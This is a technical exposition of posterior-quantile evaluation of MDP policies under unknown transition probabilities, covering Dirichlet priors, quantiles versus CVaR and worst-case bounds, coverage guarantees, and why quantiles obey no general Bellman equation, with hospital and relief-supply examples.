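# Posterior-quantile evaluation of policies in Markov decision processes with unknown transition probabilities

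## Policy evaluation when transition probabilities are unknown

A Markov decision process (MDP) models repeated decisions under chance. At each step, a system is in some state, a decision maker picks an action and receives a reward, and the system moves at random to a next state. Researchers use MDPs to study stock control, machinery replacement, marketing and medical treatment. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and policy evaluation means working out how much reward a given policy will bring on average.

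When the transition probabilities are known, evaluating a policy means solving a set of linear equations. Usually they must be estimated from limited data. Delage and Mannor (2010) observe in *Percentile Optimization for Markov Decision Processes with Parameter Uncertainty* that, as a result, a policy's performance often differs substantially from what its designer expected. A Bayesian approach uses a posterior distribution over the transition models that remain possible given the data. Each model implies a value for the policy, so there is also a distribution over values, and a low quantile of it can serve as a cautious estimate.

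Decision makers need such an estimate when they must use a fixed data set to decide whether to adopt a policy they cannot try first. For example, a hospital may be considering a new treatment rule, or a relief agency may have to choose a reordering rule for food and medicine before a famine develops.

### Value when the model is known

A finite or "tabular" MDP has finitely many states and actions. Taking action a in state s earns the reward r(s,a), and the system then moves to state s′ with probability P(s′|s,a). For each state-action pair, these probabilities form a vector that sums to one, and the transition model P is the collection of these vectors. A policy π gives the probability π(a|s) of choosing each action in each state. The discount factor γ, with 0 ≤ γ < 1, weights a reward t steps ahead by γᵗ.

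The value V(s) is the expected discounted reward from starting in s and following π:

V(s) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

Q(s,a) is the same expectation when the first action is a, whatever π recommends, and π takes over afterwards. The two quantities determine each other:

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ Σₛ′ P(s′|s,a) V(s′)

V(s) = Σₐ π(a|s) Q(s,a)

Substituting the first line into the second gives the Bellman equation, which ties the value of each state to the values of the states that may follow it. For a fixed policy the equation is linear. Average the transition vectors and rewards over the actions that π would choose, and write the results as a matrix P, with one row per state, and a vector r. Then V = r + γPV, and rearranging gives

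V = (I − γP)⁻¹r

where I is the identity matrix. The inverse always exists for γ below 1, because it equals the convergent sum I + γP + γ²P² + …, whose successive terms hold the discounted chances of being in each state one step on, two steps on, and so forth.

In a hypothetical hospital ward, a patient who is ill today and receives the standard treatment will tomorrow have recovered with probability 0.6, still be ill with probability 0.3, or have died with probability 0.1. Recovery earns a reward of 1 and every other outcome earns 0. Both recovery and death end the process, and the discount factor γ is 0.95 per day. The Bellman equation for the ill state is V = 0.95 × (0.6 + 0.3V), so V = 0.57/0.715, or about 0.80. A second treatment leads to recovery or continued illness with probability 0.5 each. Using it for one day and then returning to the standard treatment has Q = 0.95 × (0.5 + 0.5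 × 0.80), or about 0.85, which is better than using the standard treatment throughout.

### From counts to a distribution over models

Suppose the three probabilities are unknown, and the ward has a record of nine patient-days under the standard treatment. Six ended in recovery, three in continued illness and none in death. The obvious estimates of the probabilities are the observed frequencies, 2/3, 1/3 and 0. They give V = 0.93, but they assume that patients never die.

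Mannor, Simester and colleagues (2007), in *Bias and Variance Approximation in Value Function Estimates*, use frequencies of this kind and explicitly state the limitations. Every state-action pair must appear in the data at least once, and they treat any unobserved transition as impossible. For untried actions, they use a Bayesian approach.

The usual Bayesian tool is the Dirichlet distribution, a probability distribution over probability vectors. With parameters φ₁, …, φₖ, one for each possible next state, its density at the vector (p₁, …, pₖ) is proportional to the product of the terms pᵢ raised to the power φᵢ − 1. If the data contain nᵢ moves to state i, their likelihood is proportional to the product of the terms pᵢ raised to the power nᵢ. Bayes' rule multiplies the two expressions, the exponents add, and the result is again Dirichlet, with parameters φᵢ + nᵢ. The prior parameters therefore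 act as pseudo-counts, imaginary observations that the analyst adds to the real ones. With one pseudo-count per outcome the ward's record gives:

| | Recovered | Still ill | Dead | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior pseudo-counts | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Observed counts | 6 | 3 | 0 | 9 |
| Posterior parameters | 7 | 4 | 1 | 12 |
| Posterior mean probability | 0.58 | 0.33 | 0.08 | |
| Posterior standard deviation | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.08 | |

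The mean of each probability is its parameter divided by the total φ₀. *Bias and Variance in Value Function Estimation* (Mannor, Simester and colleagues, 2004) gives the variance as φᵢ(φ₀ − φᵢ)/(φ₀²(φ₀ + 1)). The variance is roughly inversely proportional to the amount of data, so a record ten times as long with the same frequencies would cut the standard deviation of the recovery probability from 0.14 to 0.05.

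The zero in the table has become a death rate of 8%, which comes entirely from the pseudo-count. A pseudo-count of 0.1 per outcome would have made it 1%. With only three outcomes, a few more weeks of records would make this choice matter little, but large problems need far more data to outweigh the prior. Valdettaro and Faisal (2024), in *Offline Bayesian Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification and Posterior Value Optimisation*, studied sepsis treatment using intensive-care records sorted into 752 states and 25 actions, and excluded any action with fewer than five visits in a given state. They chose a pseudo-count of 0.072 per next state by a standard model-selection procedure. Over 752 next states, this adds about 54 imaginary observations to as few as five real ones, and transitions in the resulting model were essentially random. When they instead used a sparse prior that allowed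 only death and the next states on record, the values changed markedly. They name this sensitivity to the prior as a key limitation. It also affects any quantile of the posterior, most of all where data are scarce.

### Uncertainty about the model and chance within it

Uncertainty about the ward's true recovery rate is epistemic uncertainty, which concerns the transition model and would shrink with more data. Even a doctor who knew the rate exactly could not say whether a particular patient will recover, because the transitions themselves are random and more data would not change that.

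Ghavamzadeh, Mannor and colleagues (2015), in *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning*, separate the two with a pair of thought experiments. Run one policy many times in a single known MDP, and the total reward varies from run to run through chance alone. Alternatively, draw many MDPs from the posterior, run the policy often enough in each to get a reliable average, and compare the averages. Their spread is due to uncertainty about the model. If G is the discounted reward of one run, the two parts add up:

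Var(G) = Var(E[G | P]) + E[Var(G | P)]

The first term is epistemic. The inner expectation E[G | P] is the value V under model P, so the term is the variance of V across plausible models. Valdettaro and Faisal computed both terms for a policy in a small simulated grid, where a random push sometimes overrode the chosen move. The epistemic term always became small as the data set grew, while the other term grew with the strength of the push.

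Whether the randomness of outcomes or the error in the estimated model matters more depends on who bears the outcome. Mannor and colleagues used the records of a mail-order company with about 1.72 million customers, and modelled each customer as an MDP with 64 states in which the company either mails a catalogue or does not. Individual purchases are highly random, but the company cares about average profit per customer, and this randomness averages out across customers. Errors in the estimated model don't average out, because they affect all the customers at once. When Mannor and colleagues split the data into segments and recomputed the value of the company's own policy from each, the standard deviation across segments was still about 5% of the value at roughly 1.5 million transactions per segment, and about 3% at 16 million. Some of that spread comes from estimating the rewards as well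 as the transitions. Even so, millions of transactions can leave an error large enough for a manager to notice.

The same reasoning applies to relief supplies. Meraklı and Küçükyavuz (2019), in *Risk Aversion to Parameter Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes*, consider an agency that reorders perishable goods during a slow-onset disaster, with erratic demand and a supply that depends on donations. When costs are summed over many kinds of item, the random variation in each largely averages out, and the unknown parameters become the main source of risk. A cautious estimate of V protects against using the wrong model, but someone with a single stake, such as one patient, can still have a bad outcome by chance when the model is right.

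### The posterior distribution of a value and its quantiles

The nine patient-days of data on the ill patient are consistent with a range of transition probabilities, which give different values of V. If the daily probabilities of recovery, continued illness and death are 0.70, 0.28 and 0.02, V = 0.91. The posterior mean probabilities give V = 0.81, and probabilities of 0.45, 0.35 and 0.20 give V = 0.64. The last case is plausible because, under the posterior in the table, the chance that the daily death rate exceeds 20% is about 9%. Since each plausible P has its own V, the posterior over P induces a posterior over V(s) for every state and over Q(s,a) for every state-action pair.

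Each draw of P must be used for all future steps, because the true transition vector, though unknown, does not change. A patient who is still ill on the fifth day therefore faces the same probabilities as on the first. Benyamine, Grand-Clément and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Programming for Epistemic Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes*, call this the static case and distinguish it from one in which the model is redrawn at every step. This difference greatly affects computation.

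The posterior mean of V generally differs from the value computed from the posterior mean of P, because V depends nonlinearly on P through a matrix inverse.

The α-quantile of a random quantity X is the smallest number z for which the probability that X is at most z reaches α:

q_α(X) = inf{z : Pr(X ≤ z) ≥ α}

Song, Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Evolving Robustness-Exploration Trade-off in Online Reinforcement Learning via Quantile Bayesian Risk MDPs*, use this definition. Lobo, Zick and colleagues (2024), in *Percentile Criterion Optimization in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, use the finance term value at risk (VaR) and define it as the largest t for which the probability that X is at least t is 1 − α or more. For a value under a Dirichlet posterior the definitions agree, since V varies continuously with P and the posterior has no gaps. They can differ on a small sample of values. Suppose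 ten draws of the ward's model gave values of 0.55, 0.66, 0.72, 0.77, 0.80, 0.83, 0.86, 0.88, 0.91 and 0.93. At α = 0.2 the formula above gives 0.66, the second lowest, and Lobo and colleagues' definition gives 0.72. With thousands of draws the difference is negligible.

The posterior quantile value is the α-quantile of V(s) or Q(s,a) when the whole model is drawn once from the posterior. If it equals 0.66 at α = 0.05, there is a 95% posterior probability that the policy's true value is at least 0.66. The true value is the policy's expected reward over the randomness of individual runs, and the 95% probability depends on the chosen prior.

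Below, α is the probability in the lower tail, so a small α gives a cautious estimate. *Optimizing Percentile Criterion Using Robust MDPs* (2019) describes 0.05 as a common choice. Benyamine and colleagues instead define value at risk at level α as the (1 − α)-quantile, so their 0.95 is 0.05 here. Meraklı and Küçükyavuz minimise costs, so a cautious estimate lies in the upper tail, and their 0.95 also corresponds to 0.05 here once costs are written as negative rewards. Values of α near 1 give optimistic estimates. Song and colleagues raise α as data accumulate to draw a learning system towards actions it has seldom tried, which makes sense only where such experimentation is acceptable.

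The two natural alternatives to the low quantile are the posterior mean and the worst case. The posterior mean averages V over all plausible models, weighted by their probability, and suits someone content to be right on average. Worst-case evaluation takes the lowest V over a chosen set of models, as in robust MDPs. In the list of ten draws, the mean is 0.79 and the worst case is 0.55. Benyamine and colleagues treat all three as risk measures, which are rules that turn a random value into a single number. Worst-case evaluation requires choosing the set because a Dirichlet posterior excludes no transition vector. As Ghavamzadeh and colleagues point out, a minimum over everything the posterior allows is useless. On the ward, for example, the worst conceivable vector is certain death tomorrow, which makes V 0.

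Non-Bayesian methods can also put error bars on a value. *Model-based Bootstrap for Offline Policy Evaluation in Tabular Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) estimates a single model, generates artificial data sets from it, and builds confidence intervals from the spread of the recomputed values. The paper proves that these intervals are valid as the data grow. They describe how an estimate would vary over repeated data sets, whereas a posterior quantile describes what one data set and a prior jointly imply about the value, which is closer to what the hospital or the relief agency wants to know.

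### Known rewards and independent transition vectors

Two assumptions hold from here on. The first is that the rewards are known. In many applications the analyst specifies them, as Valdettaro and Faisal do by assigning 1 to recovery and 0 to death. Unknown rewards are also easier to handle than unknown transitions. Mannor and colleagues note that because V is linear in r, unbiased errors in the rewards alone add variance to the estimated value but no bias. Benyamine and colleagues call uncertain transitions with known rewards the most difficult case.

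The second assumption is that the posteriors for different state-action pairs are independent. Ghavamzadeh and colleagues describe it as common. The probability of a record of transitions is a product of the terms P(s′|s,a), each raised to the number of times that transition occurred, multiplied by factors for how the actions were chosen, which do not involve P. The assumption is convenient because the terms in P can be grouped into one factor per state-action pair. If the prior splits in the same way, so does the posterior, and the analyst can update each pair's probability vector using only its own row of counts. *Tree Exploration for Bayesian RL Exploration* (2009) uses this product form, in which the table of counts contains all the information in the data about P.

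Under independence, nothing learned about one state-action pair carries over to similar pairs, such as those involving two drugs of the same class or two neighbouring stock levels. *Optimizing Percentile Criterion Using Robust MDPs* describes hierarchical priors, which let states share information, as more practical when there are far fewer observations than states. Meraklı and Küçükyavuz drop independence and allow any joint distribution over a finite list of models.

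The values of different states can be dependent even when their transition vectors are independent. If two states both lead to a third, their values both depend on its uncertain value, so when one is lower under a given transition model, the other often is too.

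## One uncertain transition evaluated by mean, quantile, tail average and worst case

When only one transition is uncertain, a few lines of algebra give every estimate exactly. *Optimizing Percentile Criterion Using Robust MDPs* contains such an example, which Lobo and colleagues reuse. A process starts in a state with one available action, which leads to one of three end states with rewards 0.25, 0.25 and −1. Nothing happens afterwards, so discounting has no effect and the value of the starting state is the expected reward of the single move. The posterior for the transition vector is Dirichlet(10, 10, 1). With one pseudo-count per end state, this is the posterior after 18 observed moves, nine to each good state and none to the bad one. As with death in the ward's record, the bad state has positive probability only because of its pseudo-count.

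The two good states pay the same, so the value depends only on the probability p of the bad one:

V = 0.25(1 − p) − p = 0.25 − 1.25p

Merging two outcomes of a Dirichlet distribution adds their parameters. What remains is a distribution over a single probability, which statisticians call a beta distribution, and here p follows Beta(1, 20). Its density is 20(1 − p)¹⁹, and integrating gives

Pr(p > x) = (1 − x)²⁰

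### Mean and quantiles

The mean of p is 1/21, so the posterior mean of V is 0.25 − 1.25/21 = 0.190. Computing V from the mean transition vector gives the same number here because V is linear in p.

V falls as p rises, so a low quantile of V corresponds to a high value of p. The probability that p exceeds x equals α when x = 1 − α^(1/20), and substituting this into the formula for V gives

q_α = 1.25 α^(1/20) − 1

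The 20% quantile is therefore 0.153, the 5% quantile 0.076 and the 1% quantile −0.007. Inverting the formula gives a posterior probability of 0.8²⁰, or about 1.2%, that the action's value is negative.

The published figures are slightly higher than the exact 20% quantile of 0.153. Lobo and colleagues give 0.17, without stating how they computed it. Under the exact posterior, V falls below 0.17 with probability 27%. They used 100 posterior draws elsewhere in the example, and a 20% quantile estimated from 100 draws has a standard error of about 0.012, so sampling could easily produce a gap of this size. *Optimizing Percentile Criterion Using Robust MDPs* reports a guarantee of 0.16, the lowest value over a set of models meant to hold 80% of the posterior. No such set can guarantee more than 0.153, because V is at least as high as the set's lowest value with probability at least 80%. The paper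 sizes its set to hold 80% of a finite sample of models, so its guarantee can be slightly off.

### The average of the tail

The conditional value at risk (CVaR) at level α is the average of the worst α share of outcomes. Acerbi and Tasche (2001), in *Expected Shortfall*, use the name in their title for the same quantity and show that it equals the average of all the quantiles from level 0 up to α. In the example,

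CVaR_α = (1/α) ∫₀^α q_u du = (20/21) × 1.25 α^(1/20) − 1

The formula gives 0.098 at α = 0.2 and the mean, 0.190, at α = 1. As α approaches 0, it approaches −1. To calculate CVaR from a sample, the analyst sorts the values and averages the lowest fraction α. For the ten draws from the ward's posterior in the previous section, the 20% CVaR is the average of 0.55 and 0.66, or 0.605, while the 20% quantile is 0.66.

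CVaR is also a limited worst case. Simeone (2026), in *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification*, writes it as the lowest mean possible after reweighting the distribution, with no outcome's probability increased by more than a factor of 1/α. At the 20% level this factor is five, and the mean is lowest when all the weight is on models with p above 0.077. Their average p is 0.121, so the CVaR is again 0.25 − 1.25 × 0.121 ≈ 0.098.

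### The worst case in a set

For the worst case, Lobo and colleagues consider all transition vectors within an L1 distance (the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities) of 0.277 from the posterior mean. They choose this radius by sampling so that the set contains 80% of the posterior. Any probability added to the bad state must come from the good ones, so each change counts twice in the distance, and p can rise by at most 0.277/2, or 0.1385. This raises p from 0.048 to 0.186 and lowers V to 0.017. Lobo and colleagues report 0.025 because they round p to 0.18 before computing the reward.

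The posterior probability of a value below 0.017 is 1.6%. The ball was meant to give a lower bound that holds with 80% probability, but the bound it gives holds with more than 98%, partly because some of the ball's width is in directions that barely affect V, such as a shift of probability from one good state to the other.

Over all possible transition vectors, the worst case is moving to the bad state with probability 1, which gives a value of −1. Under the posterior, even a value below −0.5 has a probability of only about one in 90 million.

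### Ten times the counts

Multiplying every parameter by ten gives Dirichlet(100, 100, 10), so p follows Beta(10, 200). Its quantiles have no simple formula, but standard numerical routines compute them. Suppose the radius of the L1 ball shrinks in proportion to the standard deviation of p, from 0.277 to 0.089.

| Estimate of V | Dirichlet(10, 10, 1) | Dirichlet(100, 100, 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Posterior mean | 0.190 | 0.190 |
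| 20% quantile | 0.153 | 0.176 |
| 5% quantile | 0.076 | 0.158 |
| 1% quantile | −0.007 | 0.140 |
| 20% CVaR | 0.098 | 0.163 |
| Worst case in the L1 ball | 0.017 | 0.135 |
| Worst case over all models | −1 | −1 |

The mean does not change because the proportions are the same. The gaps between the mean and the quantiles, the CVaR and the worst case in the ball all shrink by a factor of roughly three, about the square root of ten. The worst case over all models does not change.

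The table keeps the proportions fixed to isolate the effect of the amount of data. Real data would also change the mean. If 180 more moves had all reached good states, half to each, the posterior would be Dirichlet(100, 100, 1), with a mean of 0.244 and a 20% quantile of 0.240.

The mean therefore does not indicate how much evidence it is based on. *A unified decision model for Bayesian ambiguity and non-affine statistics* (Van Oosten and Wang, 2026) illustrates this with an event that occurs in exactly half of the observations. Starting from a uniform prior, the posterior is Beta(3, 3) after four observations and Beta(6, 6) after ten. Its mean stays at 1/2 while its spread shrinks.

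### Equal quantiles with different tails

A second, untried action leads to one of two end states with rewards 0.25 and 0.13, and the prior has one pseudo-count for each. Every probability of the worse state is equally plausible, so the posterior for the action's value is uniform between 0.13 and 0.25. Its mean is 0.190 and its 20% quantile is 0.154, both within 0.001 of the figures for the original action. But the new action can never be worth less than 0.13, while the original has a 5% chance of being worth less than 0.076. Their CVaRs differ clearly, at 0.142 for the new action and 0.098 for the original.

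Following Acerbi and Tasche, the quantile is the best outcome among the worst 20% of cases, and CVaR is the average outcome among them. Simeone explains that the level α fixes how often failure (an outcome below the quantile) happens, but not how severe it is. The gap between quantile and CVaR measures that severity. It is 0.055 for the original action and 0.012 for the untried one.

This insensitivity to the tail can make a quantile rise when evidence is removed. Van Oosten and Wang propose that a cautious evaluation should never improve when beliefs become more dispersed around the same average model. Dividing the original parameters by ten, to Dirichlet(1, 1, 0.1), leaves the mean at 0.190 but raises the 20% quantile from 0.153 to 0.196, above the mean. Most of the posterior is now at values of p close to zero, and the share at large values is too small to affect the 20% quantile. The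 CVaR and the 5% quantile fall, as they should, to −0.028 and −0.133. A 20% quantile is a poor safeguard when data are scarce and the bad outcome is rare, and checking one or two lower levels takes very little computation.

The quantile of a total can also be worse than the sum of the separate quantiles. Suppose that each of two independent relief programmes has a 15% posterior probability of being worth −1 and is otherwise worth 0.25. The 20% quantile of each is 0.25, because the bad case is rarer than 20%. But the chance that at least one programme is bad is 1 − 0.85², or about 28%, so the 20% quantile of their total is −0.75. An agency that checked each programme's quantile separately would miss this risk. Acerbi and Tasche prove that the CVaR of a total is never worse than the sum of the separate CVaRs. Here each programme has a 20% CVaR of −0.69, and their total has a CVaR of −0.89,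 which is better than the sum of −1.38.

*Approximate Models and Robust Decisions* (2014) describes an argument by the economist Marzena Rostek that choosing by quantiles protects against errors in the tails of a distribution, because rearranging the probability below the quantile does not change the quantile. CVaR depends directly on the tail, which is often the least trustworthy part of a posterior. The choice between a quantile and CVaR depends on whether the analyst is more worried about a badly modelled tail or a truly bad outcome.

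### The case for the mean, and a reply

Expected-utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under uncertainty, uses the mean. Someone who takes the original action once will reach the bad state with probability 1/21, whether 1/21 is a known rate or an average over rates that might be higher or lower. Van Oosten and Wang call indifference to this distinction ambiguity neutrality. Grau-Moya, Delétang and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond Bayes-optimality*, note that any agent that maximises expected reward under its beliefs is ambiguity-neutral.

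Ranking actions by a quantile departs from expected utility and can favor an action that is more likely to lead to the bad state. An action with a known 7% chance of the bad state is worth 0.1625, which beats the original action's 20% quantile of 0.153. A decision maker who ranks by that quantile therefore prefers the known 7% chance to one that averages 4.8%. At the 5% level, the same person would accept a known 13% chance. If the bad state is worse than a reward of −1 suggests, a decision maker using expected utility would lower the reward. According to *Statistical Decision Theory Respecting Stochastic Dominance* (2023), expected utility expresses attitudes to risk through the shape of the utility function, while quantile criteria express them through the choice of level.

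Health economics has a version of this argument. *CMA or CEA?*, a paper on cost-minimisation analysis, cites Claxton's 1999 proposal that a health service should adopt the treatment with the highest expected net benefit, however uncertain the estimate.

The policy with the highest posterior mean value also earns exactly its forecast value when averaged over true models drawn from the prior and the data they generate, as Lobo, Ghavamzadeh and Petrik (2020) prove in *Soft-Robust Algorithms for Batch Reinforcement Learning*. In their simulation with five states, three actions and 100 observed transitions, policies computed from raw frequencies earned markedly less than forecast on average, while the posterior-mean policies showed no such shortfall.

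One reply to the expected-utility argument is that an estimate can be right on average and still often be too high. In the example, the true value is below the posterior mean with probability 38%. With ten times the counts, that probability rises to 46%, although the shortfalls become smaller. A hospital that has to promise a minimum level of benefit, or a funder deciding whether the evidence is good enough, may want a figure that the true value has only a 5% chance of falling below. *Optimizing Percentile Criterion Using Robust MDPs* defends the low quantile as this kind of guarantee, arguing that if it is too weak, the people responsible can collect more data or use another method. Expected-utility theory allows such a figure to be reported alongside the mean.

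The spread can also matter to an expected-utility maximiser when a single unknown rate applies to many cases. If a hospital gives the treatment to 1,000 patients and the bad state has a known rate of 1/21, it should expect about 48 bad outcomes, give or take a dozen or so. Under the posterior, there is a 5% chance that the rate exceeds 13.9%, which would mean about 139 or more bad outcomes. If harm grows faster than the number of bad outcomes, for example because the intensive-care unit fills up, the uncertain rate is worse than the known one. A utility function over the total would account for this and for how far the number might exceed 139, which the 5% quantile would not.

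The objection still applies to choosing the policy with the highest quantile, a rule known as the percentile criterion. Someone who follows this rule gives up expected value for a better guarantee, and needs a reason to care about the guarantee itself.

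## What is proved about the posterior quantile of a policy's value

The percentile criterion first appeared in a 2007 conference paper by Delage and Mannor, *Percentile Optimization in Uncertain Markov Decision Processes with Application to Efficient Exploration*. Their 2010 article extended it to several forms of uncertainty about rewards and transitions. The criterion contains the formal definition of the posterior quantile value. Let D be the data, P a transition model drawn from the posterior given D, and V_P the value vector of the policy π under P. The posterior quantile value in state s is then

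q_α(s) = inf{z : Pr(V_P(s) ≤ z | D) ≥ α}

The percentile criterion chooses a policy π and a number y together. It makes y as large as possible subject to

Pr(Σₛ μ(s)V_P(s) ≥ y | D) ≥ 1 − α

where μ(s) is the known probability of starting in state s. For a fixed policy and a Dirichlet posterior, the largest y that meets this constraint is the α-quantile of the policy's value averaged over starting states. Evaluating a policy by its quantile is therefore the inner half of the problem, and the search over policies is the outer half.

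### The guarantee and what it covers

By definition, Pr(V_P(s) ≤ z | D) is below α for every z below q_α(s). Letting z rise to q_α(s) gives Pr(V_P(s) < q_α(s) | D) ≤ α, and so

Pr(V_P(s) ≥ q_α(s) | D) ≥ 1 − α

In this statement, the data are fixed and the unknown model is random. The statement holds exactly for any amount of data, but it depends on the prior.

The guarantee also holds for a policy chosen by studying the same data. Normally, the estimate for the best-looking of many options is too high. *Decision Making and Reinforcement Learning under Parameter Uncertainty* (Mannor, 2007) gives the example of several options that all have a true mean of 1/2, where the highest sample mean is above 1/2 on average. The posterior guarantee avoids this problem because, given D, it holds for each policy separately, and any rule that picks a policy from D then picks one particular policy. The posterior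 must account for everything that influenced the choice, so the argument fails if, for example, a doctor favoured a treatment because of cases missing from the record.

The guarantee for a policy chosen using the data also relies more heavily on the prior than the guarantee for a policy fixed in advance. Suppose a hospital has tried 20 treatments on ten patients each, uses a uniform prior for every success rate, and reports the 5% quantile for the treatment with the most successes. If the true rates vary uniformly between 0 and 1, this quantile exceeds the treatment's true rate exactly 5% of the time, just as it would for a treatment picked at random. But suppose all 20 true rates are 1/2. Eight successes out of ten give a 5% quantile of 0.53, which is too high. A single treatment has a 5.5% chance of eight or more successes, but the chance that at least one of the 20 has eight or more is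 about 68%. Success rates of 0.8 or 0.9 are common under the uniform prior, so the posterior gives too little weight to the possibility that the successes were due to luck.

The guarantee applies to one state at a time. Two statements that each hold with probability 95% may hold together with a probability as low as 90%. If the values of 20 states were independent, all 20 of their 5% quantiles would be valid lower bounds with probability 0.95²⁰, or 36%. Values in an MDP usually depend on each other through shared next states, which tends to raise this figure, but not to 95% in general. Using level α/n for each of n states gives a joint guarantee. For the 752 states of the sepsis model described earlier, a joint 95% guarantee would need a level of about 0.00007 per state, which is far into a tail where the data provide little information. An analyst who cares about a mix of starting states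 should instead take the quantile of the value averaged over that mix, as the percentile criterion does.

### How the guarantee depends on the prior

In a large state space, a prior that looks neutral can outweigh the evidence. In an MDP with 50 states, a prior with one pseudo-count for each possible next state makes every transition vector equally likely in advance. If an action is tried ten times and leads to the same state every time, the posterior mean probability of that state is (1 + 10)/(50 + 10) = 11/60, or about 0.18. The 49 states that never occurred share the other 0.82.

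The quantiles are no better. The probability of the observed state has a Beta(11, 49) posterior, so the posterior chance that it exceeds 1/2 is about one in seven million. Whether the low quantile is cautious depends on which states have high value. If the observed state is worth 1 and all the others 0, the 5% quantile of the expected next-state value is 0.11, which is very pessimistic for an action that has led to the best state ten times out of ten. With these values swapped, the 5% quantile is 0.73, although the action has led to the worst state every time.

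The uniform prior is responsible because, with 50 possible outcomes, it encodes a strong belief that transitions are widely scattered. It assigns a probability of about one in 11 trillion to some state receiving more than half the transition probability. Dividing one pseudo-count equally among the 50 states, at 0.02 each, raises the posterior mean probability of the observed state to 10.02/11, or 0.91.

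Ghavamzadeh and colleagues report that Bayesian learning is often criticized for requiring a correct prior. They describe work by Fard and Pineau (2010) that replaces this assumption with a measure of how well the prior fits the data. The resulting PAC-Bayesian bounds can help an analyst decide whether to trust the posterior or the raw frequencies. Ghavamzadeh and colleagues note that this line of work had produced few empirical results at the time.

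### Repeated-sampling coverage

A guarantee that does not involve a prior would instead concern coverage, which is how often the quantile falls below the true value over repeated data sets from a fixed true model. The posterior guarantee implies that coverage is 1 − α on average over true models drawn from the prior, but not necessarily for the actual model.

With enough data, the two guarantees agree. The Bernstein–von Mises theorem gives conditions under which the posterior becomes approximately normal, centred on the usual estimate, with the same spread as that estimate's sampling error. The α-quantile of a policy's value then has coverage close to 1 − α. For a tabular MDP, this requires a fixed number of states, a non-zero probability for every transition the model allows, a prior with positive density around the true model, and growing counts for every state-action pair that the policy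 uses. The policy's value must also change at a non-zero rate as the transition probabilities change.

When data are limited, rare outcomes can make coverage differ greatly from its intended level. Take the three end states of the previous section, with rewards 0.25, 0.25 and −1, and suppose that the true probability of the bad one is 1%. The action's true value is then 0.2375. An analyst sees 20 moves and uses a pseudo-count of 0.1 for each end state. In 82% of data sets the bad state never occurs, and the 20% quantile of the value is 0.246, which is above the true value. A bound intended to hold 80% of the time holds only 18% of the time. With a pseudo-count of 1 for each end state, the bound is too cautious and holds in every data set. The two priors would give similar answers after several thousand moves, when the bad state had occurred dozens of times.

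Choosing a policy from the data can also make coverage fail, as in the example of the 20 treatments. With more patients per treatment, the quantiles would move closer to 1/2, but the 5% quantile for the best-looking of 20 equally effective treatments would still exceed that treatment's true rate far more than 5% of the time.

### Why the quantile obeys no ordinary Bellman equation

A Bellman equation for quantiles would give q_α(s) from the quantiles of the next states. A small example shows that no such equation exists.

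The process moves from a starting state to state L or state R, each with known probability 1/2. The next move wins a prize with unknown probability X in L and Y in R. Nobody has observed a move from either state, so with one pseudo-count per outcome, X and Y are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. If the prizes are such that V(L) = 2X/γ and V(R) = 2Y/γ, the value of the starting state is γ × ½ × (2X/γ + 2Y/γ) = X + Y.

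For z between 0 and 1, the probability that X + Y is at most z is z²/2, the area of a triangle, so the 10% quantile of the sum is √0.2, or about 0.447. The 10% quantile of each uniform variable is 0.1, so putting the next-state quantiles into the Bellman equation would give 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2 for the starting state. The sum falls below 0.2 with probability only 2%, because both X and Y have to be low.

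No formula can compute the starting state's quantile from only the next-state quantiles and the transition probabilities. Suppose both winning probabilities were known to be exactly 0.1. The quantiles of L and R and the transition probabilities out of the starting state would be the same as before, but the starting state's quantile would be 0.2 instead of 0.447. A formula with only these inputs would have to return both numbers. The starting state's quantile depends on the whole distribution of the next-state values, not only on their quantiles.

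Averages work in this example, since the mean of X + Y is the sum of the means. They fail for a different reason when the process can return to a state it has already visited. Benyamine and colleagues show this with a single state that pays a reward of 1 at every step. The process stays there with an unknown probability X, uniform between 0 and 1, and otherwise ends. If X is drawn once and then stays the same, the value is

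V = 1 + γX + γ²X² + … = 1/(1 − γX)

With γ = 1/2, the mean of V is 2 ln 2, or 1.386. Applying one Bellman step to this mean, with the average staying probability of 1/2, gives 1 + ½ × ½ × 1.386 = 1.347. The step changes the mean, so the mean does not satisfy the Bellman equation. Repeating the step converges to 1/(1 − ¼) = 1.333, the value of the average model.

The Bellman step underestimates the mean because X and V are positively correlated. When X is high, the process is more likely to stay, and staying is also worth more. The true mean is 1 + γE[XV], but the Bellman step computes 1 + γE[X]E[V], which omits γ times the covariance of X and V. The covariance is about 0.079 and γ = 1/2, so the step gives 1.347 instead of 1.386, a difference of about 0.040 when computed from unrounded values.

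The 10% quantile satisfies the Bellman equation in this one-state example. V rises with X, so its 10% quantile occurs at X = 0.1 and equals 1/(1 − 0.05), or about 1.053. Taking the 10% quantile of 1 + ½ × X × 1.053 gives 1.053 again. A quantile can therefore satisfy a Bellman equation in a particular MDP, but this does not hold in general.

### Models drawn once and models redrawn at every step

The figures for the one-state example are for the static case, in which the model is drawn once. In the case that Benyamine and colleagues call resampled, a new model is drawn at each step, so each step's staying probability is independent of the later ones. The mean value then exactly equals the value of the average model, 1.333, and the Bellman equation holds for the mean. The standard deviation of V falls from 0.28 in the static case to 0.20 in the resampled one, because good and bad draws partly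 cancel.

Resampling suits a process whose probabilities vary from step to step, such as a ward whose recovery rate depends on which team is on duty each day. If the rate is fixed but unknown, the resampled model would understate both the mean and the spread here.

### Which risk measures survive

The main theorem of Benyamine and colleagues settles which summaries of an uncertain value can obey a Bellman equation in general. It concerns risk measures, written ρ, that meet three conditions:

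- ρ depends only on the probability distribution of the value (law-invariance).
- If one value is at least as high as another under every model, ρ gives it at least as high a number (monotonicity).
- ρ does not assign the same number to everything.

The mean, the quantile, CVaR, the lowest possible value and the highest possible value all qualify. The Bellman step for ρ takes a number v(s′) for each next state and returns

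ρ(Σₛ′ P(s′|s)[r(s,s′) + γv(s′)])

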